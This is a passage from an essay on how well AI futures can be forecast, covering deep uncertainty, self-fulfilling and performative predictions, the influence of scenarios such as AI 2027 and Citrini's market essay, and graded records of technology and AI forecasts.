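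The weakness of the reply is that it requires only consistency. An official who gives an event a 5% chance of happening and a 95% chance of not happening is as consistent as one who reverses the numbers, and logic alone gives a minister no reason to listen to either. Many people would also refuse the bets. Asked about unemployment in 2060, someone might buy the ticket only below 10 cents and sell it only above 70. That range seems a more honest description of her opinion than 40%.

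Two people can also give the same probability for very different reasons. For example, a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed, which could be biased to any degree, both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, the chance rises to 50.5% for the first coin and 92% for the second (by Laplace's method, with every degree of bias equally likely at the start). The two original figures are equally good for a single bet today, but not for a decision that a government could postpone, because a little more evidence might change the second one completely. Most probabilities about the long-term effects of AI could change as easily as the second coin's.

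Whether such a figure is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £20 billion. On average, it is worth its price if the chance of the loss is above 5%. Estimates ranging from 0.2% to 12%, like the ten-year base rates above, fall on both sides of that threshold, so they do not settle the decision. If the loss would be £1,000 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and even the lowest estimate exceeds it. Where the estimates do not settle the decision, Lempert and his co-authors would look for a policy that does reasonably well across many futures.

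### How far ahead one can see

None of these arguments rules out predicting whether AI will reach a level of ability that people can already describe and measure. A forecaster can have good grounds for predicting the next few doublings of a steady trend. Ten or twenty years out, she has little to go on beyond her choice of base rate, and the argument from novelty is a fair criticism of anyone who gives a precise figure.

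Dates become uncertain sooner. On the task-length trend, two reasonable readings of the same data already give dates nearly a year apart for a target two or three years away. A forecaster can give an honest range of dates, but over longer periods the range soon becomes too wide for decisions that depend on the year.

Popper and MacIntyre's arguments are most convincing when applied to how a technology will work. If a technology depends on a method that nobody has thought of yet, people can predict what it will do but not how it will do it. AI changes so quickly that this could be true of systems built next year. Being unable to predict how AI systems will work matters for safety, because a government that wants to inspect them needs to know how developers build them.

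The effects on society are the hardest to foresee, and the arguments from novelty and deep uncertainty are strongest here. Conditional forecasts can still help for a few years. McDonough thinks an economist might predict the effect of a precisely specified stimulus over the next few years, but not over ten and certainly not over fifty. Much of what happens later will depend on decisions that governments and companies have not yet made.

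Predictions of anything that depends on discoveries are probably limited less by the number of years ahead than by how much people, or AI systems, learn in those years. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, and forecasters could once predict AI about four years ahead, they can now predict it about two years ahead.

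## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can change the outcome because people may read it and act differently. A prediction is self-altering if publishing it raises or lowers the chance of what it predicts. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the mythical king whose father heard a prophecy that his son would kill him and abandoned the child, which helped bring about the killing.

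*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes predictions that are false when first made but become true because people believe them. In his example, customers of a sound bank hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their savings. The bank then fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. A self-defeating prediction fails because people believe it. For example, a forecast that a disease will spread widely can lead to drastic measures that contain it. The forecast may then look mistaken, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out.

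AI scenarios are especially likely to have such effects, because their authors write for the people whose decisions they describe.

### Whether a public forecast can be accurate

Some social scientists concluded that nobody could predict society in public. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the idea to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible. The argument runs:

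1. People who read a forecast about society may act on it.
2. Their actions change the chance of the event.
3. If the forecaster revises the figure to allow for their reaction, they react to the revised figure, and so on without end.
4. Therefore, nobody can publish an accurate forecast about society, except by luck.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered this argument in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, writing about election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani later described the third premise as an infinite regress in *Reflexive Prediction*. They accepted that people react, but showed that, under certain conditions, there is a figure that will be right after people have reacted to it.

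Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that AI will cause some serious harm. The higher the figure, the more care companies take, so the actual chance becomes 0.6 − 0.4p. If she publishes 60%, the chance falls to 36%. If she then publishes 36%, companies take less care and the chance rises to about 46%. Further corrections give 42%, then 43%, after which the changes are too small to matter. To find the forecast that stays accurate once published, she could instead solve p = 0.6 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.6/1.4, or about 43%.

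An accurate figure exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that the resulting chance never jumps as the published figure changes. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the resulting chance cannot be lower, and if she publishes 100%, it cannot be higher. Since the resulting chance never jumps, it must equal the published figure at some value from 0% to 100%. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a more general version of this argument, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

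Repeatedly correcting a forecast for its own effect does not always make it accurate. Suppose that publishing a forecast of p made the event's probability 1 − p. A forecaster who started at 60% would then alternate between 60% and 40% forever, even though a forecast of 50% would be accurate.

If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no accurate figure to publish. Suppose the risk is 60%, and a government will cut it to 10%, but only if the published figure is 50% or more. Any published figure below 50% is too low, because the risk stays at 60%, and any other figure is too high, because the risk falls to 10%.

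| Published risk | Actual risk if companies react gradually | Actual risk if government acts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 52% | 60% |
| 43% | 43% | 60% |
| 49% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |

The old argument is right in this case, but the case assumes that the forecaster knows the government's exact threshold. Suppose she knows only that it is somewhere between 40% and 60%, with every value equally likely. If she publishes 46%, she can expect about a 29% chance that the government will act, which makes the overall risk 0.29 × 10% + 0.71 × 60%, or about 46%. Her figure is accurate given what she knows. Reactions also tend to be smoother when thousands of companies and officials each have their own threshold.

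The 1954 result has other limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Even when an accurate prediction exists, the forecaster can calculate it only if she knows how people will react to it. Anyone writing an AI scenario would have to know in advance how the US and Chinese governments will respond to it.

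### Performative prediction

Computer scientists met the same problem when companies began to base decisions on machine-learning models. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome being predicted. In their example, a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

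They distinguish two goals for a forecaster, stability and optimality. A prediction is stable if it is the best one for the world that results from publishing it, like the 43% above. It is optimal if no other prediction would score better, with each scored in the world that would result from publishing it. A stable prediction may not be optimal. Suppose a bank charges a certain kind of borrower more interest when it predicts a higher chance of default, and this makes the actual chance 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the bank's prediction. The stable prediction is 75%, with an expected Brier score of about 0.188. If the bank predicts 83% instead, the actual chance rises to 77%. That prediction is too high, but its expected score is slightly better, at 0.183, because outcomes are easier to predict the further their chance is from 50%. The rule that forecasters do best by stating their honest probability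 therefore assumes that the forecast does not affect the event.

Companies usually deal with such effects by retraining their models on new data, much as the forecaster makes repeated corrections. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if a small change in the model has only a small effect on people's behaviour and certain other conditions hold.

In 2025 Perdomo found that, without that condition, a forecaster can still be right on average if she sometimes chooses her figure at random, even when the reaction jumps. Suppose she faces the government with the 50% threshold many times and publishes 49% on about 78% of occasions and 50% on the rest. Harm would follow 60% of the lower forecasts and 10% of the higher ones. Overall, it would occur just over 49% of the time, matching her average forecast.

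Grouped together, her forecasts of "about 50%" would look well calibrated, but they would be nearly useless, with a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass much stricter tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Her method would also fail if an official discovered it, because he would realise that the event had a 60% chance when she said "49%", and would act on that.

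Perdomo's forecaster learns how people react by publishing forecasts and watching what happens. The error shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. A bank that makes thousands of loans can learn this way, but forecasters writing a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence cannot, because they would get at most one round.

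### Whether a story about a race encourages one

When a prediction is self-fulfilling, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose two governments trust a published forecast of the chance that they will race to build dangerous AI, and neither wants to be the only one holding back. If the published chance is below 50%, both feel safe and the actual chance is 5%. If it is 50% or more, both feel threatened and the actual chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would then be equally accurate, and the forecaster's choice between them would determine the actual chance of a race. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows with a mathematical example that methods that look only for stable predictions can settle on the worst prediction available.

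The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* depicts a race between the United States and China. In a footnote, the group acknowledges that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect. They write that they "emphatically are not doing this" and hope that the events they depict never happen. Their scenario could still help bring those events about, just as the customers in Merton's example caused their bank to fail without wanting it to.

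Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, criticised the story soon after it came out in April 2025. Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* reproduces her post, in which she calls trying to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She objected that the team made the future look inevitable by emphasising their forecasting credentials, and that they did not point out where people could change it. In the interview that follows, she compares the effect to venture capital, where excitement about a company attracts the money that makes it win.

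Her interviewer connected this to conflict between states. Officials who believe a rival wants to escalate will read each of its actions as confirmation and respond in ways that cause real escalation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of artificial general intelligence makes the technology seem inevitable, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm existing systems cause. So a belief that the race is unstoppable could lead a government to join it or give up on regulating it.

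According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the team did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to influence events that much. He said they would publish recommendations later, which people would understand better once they knew where things were heading by default. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than relying on a few powerful people. Huang considered this reasonable, but thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence and should have held the story back until the recommendations were ready.

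The team published its recommendations in *AI 2040* about fifteen months later. Kokotajlo seems to have underestimated the story's audience, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put in the millions when introducing a podcast interview with him. But a large audience is not evidence that anyone raced harder. Huang reports only one reader's reaction, from a friend in AI safety who found the story depressing. Companies were already competing to build advanced AI before April 2025, so their continued competition would not show that the story influenced them.

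The story could also have the opposite effect. In the race ending, the AI systems kill everyone, so a leader who believed the whole story would have a strong reason not to race. A leader who believed that China would race but dismissed the extinction as science fiction would have a reason to speed up. The story is therefore most likely to encourage racing among readers who believe in the race but not the extinction, and its authors cannot control which parts readers believe.

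The criticism gives forecasters a good reason to show readers where they could intervene, but it does little to justify keeping an honest forecast secret. If two governments are already likely to race, withholding the forecast would not make them trust each other and would leave everyone else less prepared.

### The market fall of February 2026

Tracking share prices is one way to look for a scenario's effects, because they change within minutes and are public. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a memo from June 2028. The firm introduces it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, AI has replaced masses of office workers, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

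The essay spread widely online, and on Monday the S&P 500 fell 1%. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026), published in *Entrepreneur*, linked the two and noted that many of the companies in the essay had suffered large losses, including IBM, whose shares fell 13%. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the essay may have been one cause of that week's fall.

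The fall had other possible causes. On the Saturday, President Trump had raised a new tariff from 10% to 15%, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Investors had also been selling technology shares for weeks. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traces the series of falls to 30 January, when Anthropic released software that customised its AI for work such as sales and marketing. Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the essay, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. Fear of AI could evidently cause a larger fall without Citrini's essay.

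The timing does not settle whether the essay caused the fall. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, observed that the index opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before it fell. That is a little surprising if a weekend essay had frightened investors, but the same is true of the tariff news, which also came out that weekend.

The share prices of individual companies are more informative. Bloomberg's *Stocks Hit by AI-Disruption Fears as IBM Tumbles* connects IBM's fall to an announcement by Anthropic that its AI could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language used mainly on IBM's kind of machine. CrowdStrike, a security company, fell 9.8%, and PBS mentioned a new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws. These two falls are therefore poor evidence that the essay had an effect. DoorDash, which delivers meals, and American Express each fell more than 6.5%. Their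 falls are better evidence, because Bloomberg linked the losses among delivery and payment companies to the essay, and no AI product released that day offers an obvious alternative explanation.

An event study can separate such effects more carefully by comparing each share's movement with the movement expected from its usual relationship to the market. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) did this for the days around 24 February and found the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue was most exposed to AI tools for modernising software. Anthropic's announcement could explain that pattern at least as well as the essay could, and the study cannot separate their effects because it covered the day before and the day after. A better test would compare companies Citrini named with similar companies it did not name.

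The essay probably moved some share prices, but the evidence does not show that it caused the fall in the whole market. A fall in prices would also not make the essay self-fulfilling unless the reaction made mass unemployment or a 38% crash more likely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10% fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would reduce US economic growth by about half a percentage point. If the effect is proportional, a 1% fall lasting as long would reduce growth by about 0.05 points, which is far too little to produce the depression described in the essay. The main cause of that depression is AI doing people's jobs.

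The episode suggests that a disclaimer does little to stop a scenario from influencing people. Citrini said plainly that it was not making a prediction, and some investors seem to have sold shares anyway. They may even have read the disclaimer and acted sensibly, since reading a scenario can lead someone to assign a 3% chance to a disaster she had never considered. An exploratory scenario can therefore change the future even if it is published without a probability.

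### Forecasts with an "if"

A forecaster can often avoid the problem by making her forecast conditional on the reaction. In the case with the 50% threshold, no single figure was accurate, but she could truthfully publish two: a 60% risk if the government does nothing and a 10% risk if it acts. The government's response does not make either figure wrong. Two figures are also more useful than one, because they show how much acting would reduce the risk.

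The Government Office for Science similarly leaves UK government action out of its five AI scenarios so that officials can stress-test policies against them. Its warning that AI could cause serious harm "without government intervention" is also conditional, so a successful intervention would not contradict it.

Making a forecast conditional protects it only from reactions that the condition covers. Suppose insurers read that the risk is 60% if the government does nothing, and refuse to cover companies that take no precautions. The risk without government action might then fall to 45%, and the published figure would be wrong. The office's scenarios leave out decisions by British ministers, but foreign governments and AI companies can also read them and react.

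Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because if the government acts, nobody will observe what would have happened otherwise. The British government already runs the AI Security Institute, which helped to write the scenarios, so by 2030 nobody will observe a Britain whose government left AI alone. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead. His team give Plan A, or something like it, at most a 20% chance of happening, so by their estimate his forecast will probably never apply. Even if it does and no catastrophe follows, that would hardly distinguish his 15% from a critic's 5%, since those forecasts imply an 85% and a 95% chance of avoiding one.

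A forecaster who is confident that the government will act can therefore exaggerate the danger of inaction with little risk of being proved wrong. Researchers can partly check her claim using other evidence. If some countries act and others do not, researchers can compare them, but the countries that did nothing may have been in less danger to begin with. Researchers can also test the steps in her reasoning, for example by checking in a laboratory whether an AI system can do what she says would make it dangerous.

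The same difficulty affects any warning that people heed. Suppose a forecaster warns of a 60% risk, the government acts, and no harm follows. The forecaster says the action cut the risk to 10%. A critic says the risk was already 10% and the action achieved nothing. Both put the risk after the action at 10%, so the outcome would favour neither of them, whether or not harm occurred. It could have helped to settle their dispute only if the government had ignored the warning. The absence of harm would then have favoured the critic by about two to one, because the critic gave it a 90% chance and the forecaster 40%.

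In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. That outcome alone doesn't show whether the repairs worked or the danger had been small. Engineers' records show that they found and fixed faults that would have disrupted payments and other services. But countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. Nobody could compare countries in this way if an AI system endangered all of them at once.

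## How accurate technology forecasts and AI scenarios have been

Most technology forecasts are not warnings, so comparing them with events is easier than judging the repairs made before 2000. Researchers have graded many long-range forecasts from the twentieth century. The record for AI is much shorter, and the forecasters themselves compiled much of it.

### Twentieth-century forecasts

In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel grade the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely in 1967, and it judged that fewer than half had arrived by 2000. If "very likely" meant at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. In computing and communications, however, about 80% of their forecasts came true. Albright attributed this to steady trends in cost and performance, which forecasters could extrapolate.

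Carie Mullins (2012), at the consultancy Tauri Group, graded hundreds of technology forecasts, counting each as a success if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval. A forecast for 20 years ahead could therefore be off by six years either way and still count. Forecasts for the next few years succeeded more often than those for more than a decade ahead, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on other methods.

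Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) studied 1990s forecasts of military technology around 2020. The experts they recruited to grade the forecasts rated them fairly accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored clearly higher than those about physical effects, such as weapons and armour.

In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, graded 433 predictions, many of them made decades ahead, from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It judged 165 right, 199 wrong and 69 ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous ones, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 37%. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, thought this record seemed fine.

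But a success rate of 45% means little unless one knows how hard the predictions were, as Luke Muehlhauser pointed out in a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He found that most old forecasts were too vague to grade, that few forecasters had stated how confident they were, and that graders rarely had a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with. He concluded that such studies provide little evidence about whether people can forecast decades ahead.

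This criticism weakens the comparison between fields less than it weakens the overall scores. Albright's panel found forecasts about information technology more accurate than the rest, and so did Kott and Perconti's graders. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting AI capabilities, though both groups of forecasts covered decades when computer chips improved unusually steadily.

### The 2021 story

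Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. An outside reader graded its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

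Accuracy fell from year to year, as one would expect in a story where each year builds on the last. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo's accurate predictions were mostly technical, and *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists several. He foresaw that programs for predicting text would become chatbots, then systems that reason by writing notes to themselves, and then agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which was roughly right. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, but it was milder than he feared. He thought the internet would split into separate ideological camps, and it did not split in that way. He also predicted that chatbots would shift people's political views, and now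 says he was "probably just wrong" about their persuasiveness.

These technical predictions would have sounded like science fiction to most people in 2021, but Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought they seemed about right. His success therefore owed a lot to taking seriously what a few insiders already believed, which made the story very useful to readers who didn't know any.

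Selection is a bigger problem for this evidence. People still talk about the essay because it did well. Suppose 200 people had published detailed stories about AI in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of doing this well by luck. About four of the stories would now seem impressively accurate, and hardly anyone would remember the rest. Nobody has collected the forgotten stories, so nobody knows how many there were. *AI 2027* is a better test because Kokotajlo was already known for the 2021 essay, and many people were following the new forecast before its accuracy could be checked.

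### Grading *AI 2027*

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of *AI 2027* in February 2026, they gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is how fast the quantity moved relative to the story. A multiplier of 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, the leading AI companies in the story are worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion six months later, in October, so the multiplier for that rise is 2/6, or about 0.33.

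| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The clearest error was in the forecast of the software-repair score. The best system had scored 72% when the forecast was made, so the forecast implied a gain of 13 points in a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5 points. Revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, and computing power grew mostly on schedule.

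The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged the category means, which put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The results differ because seven of the predictions concern computing power. If those seven had all been exactly on pace, a mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged only about 53%. Averaging by category reduces the extent to which the computing-power predictions obscure slower progress elsewhere. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer this method because they were much less sure what AI would be able to do with a given amount of computing power than how much of it companies would buy.

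They chose the less flattering average, which counts in their favour, but grading their own forecast still leaves room for judgement. For the length of software tasks that AI can complete, they give a pace of 1.04 against a typical run of their 2025 model and 0.66 against the curve they published, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw only that curve, so 0.66 seems the fairer grade for the published forecast.

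The hardest quantity to grade was how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the second half of the story. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the team's own score for this measure was 17%, and argued that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that the score was low mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the starting point, in early 2025. He said this moved the whole line down, but its slope was about as expected. In the same discussion, Lifland said the figure meant that progress was 17% slower than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%, so it was unclear to readers what the number measured.

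Outsiders cannot observe this speed-up directly, and the evidence conflicts. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later reported in a survey that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. Even if they were right, research as a whole would speed up by less, because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run.

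In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). This figure is not directly comparable with the February one because they had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test-score predictions that had missed and the late-2025 forecasts of computing power, most of which had been on pace. Some of the improvement was real, since revenue and company valuations had both risen quickly since February.

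Their worst numerical miss in August was public interest in AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, but they thought AI had obviously become a bigger public issue and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right, but their doubts invite suspicion because they raised them only after the forecast missed. An independent grader would be better placed to judge.

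A pace below 100% is also roughly what the AI 2027 team should have expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario, because most of the team expected slower progress. If the team believed that, it gave about an 80% chance to events running behind the story, as they did through mid-2026. So the delay is not strong evidence against the team's judgement, but it is a good reason not to treat the story's dates as a schedule.

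The multiplier also can't show when events have taken a different direction rather than just happening late. In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and made computing power a national priority. In August 2026 the team judged that nothing of the sort had happened. Scoring this as "0% pace" would suggest that it is still going to happen.

### How the authors changed their dates

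At publication, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would be explosively accelerating its own development by 2028. During 2025, he pushed his forecasts later. By January 2026, his median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI.

In April 2026 they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. Both forecasters now thought that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of the five and a half they had assumed before. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of work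 to one. Reaching one year instead of three takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, so at four months each, this change alone moved his date forward by about six months.

The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates only slightly, but it states that the team had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. The supplementary material implied that they did, while some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. From then on, every date was conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. If governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to say whether the earlier forecasts were wrong.

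A much larger change came in November. METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2⁰·⁸, taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale). On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the team's model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of appearing by November.

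This is why they now expected AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI would surpass top experts at almost every kind of intellectual work before 2028.

If METR's estimate is right, the team's own model did badly. A model that had given the speed-up a 20% chance would have beaten it by at least five to one. But the estimate is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation implies a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how METR reached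 its conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation, which is that Anthropic had probably also increased the computing power available for experiments faster than usual. In one model of AI research, growing computing power at twice the usual rate would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts the polls in which Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times faster, because even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

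Other observers have moved in the same direction as the team, but less far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The forecasting company FutureSearch was more cautious from the start. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published in April, one forecaster moved their median for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031 after seeing how much of the scenario had begun to come true. This second opinion is useful but not fully independent, because FutureSearch helped write the original timeline forecast.

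Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, and these authors publish and explain their changes, which few forecasters do. But Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by about a year and a half in a single quarter, when the event was forecast to be less than four years away. A ministry that had planned around his January date would have needed a new plan by April.

### How forecasting panels did

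Panels of forecasters are a useful comparison because they answered narrower questions and weren't defending a scenario of their own. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast dangers to humanity and answered many short-term questions. When the institute checked the short-term answers in 2025, it found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these questions was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025.

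Later panels had more recent evidence but mostly still underestimated AI progress. The table includes forecasts by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and graded his own and others' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI 2025 survey) | 88% | 81% |
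| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (LEAP median) | 3–4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

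The AI 2025 survey, which collected forecasts for that year, was too optimistic about software repair but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027*, which many people had dismissed as hype, made the same two errors. In its scenario, the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

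LEAP's forecast for task length, made in spring 2026, was overtaken unusually quickly, with a model reaching the bottom of the range within weeks. METR has found that the length of tasks AI completes half of the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the measure LEAP forecast kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about ten hours by the end of 2026. Todd had predicted six. Forecasters who expect a fast trend to slow down will often be right, so this does not show that LEAP's panelists were careless, even though the trend didn't slow down in this case.

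Todd gives much the same explanation for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster trend. He also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled may soon rise quickly.

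These misses are correlated. The questions about mathematics, programming, task length and revenue all depended partly on whether the faster trend would continue, so a forecaster who got that wrong was likely to miss them all. Ten such misses may therefore reflect one large mistake, and forecasters who did well may have been right about only one thing. If companies had run out of ways to improve their models in 2025, the cautious panelists' forecasts would have proved more accurate than those in *AI 2027*.

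But participants in the tournament overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen from clean electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Forecasters therefore don't consistently underestimate technological progress, so shortening every predicted date would not correct their errors.

### Famous mathematical problems

Forecasts about mathematics were off by much more. According to Todd, in a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. A year later, LEAP's experts were far more optimistic, giving a median chance of 60% by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

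Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A proof of probably the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, also made using AI. LEAP's 60% now gets a good Brier score of 0.16, where 1 is the worst possible, because the forecast was only about whether the event would happen by 2040. The score doesn't reflect how surprising the date was. Spread evenly over 15 years, 60% is about 4% a year, and the event came in roughly the first year. Todd's 7% had a closer deadline and scores 0.86. A forecast with a distant deadline can therefore score well and still leave a government unprepared.

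Part of the problem was using human mathematicians as the reference for AI. Todd assumed a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new. Mathematicians had good reasons to think so, because the two had always required different talents in people. Extrapolating past trends could not have shown whether this was also true of AI.

Predictions about what AI will be unable to do can also be wrong. In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions for that year. One was that AI, without special help, would probably still be unable to play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps, and in June a newer model finished a similar game in about 50 hours.

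### Capabilities and social effects

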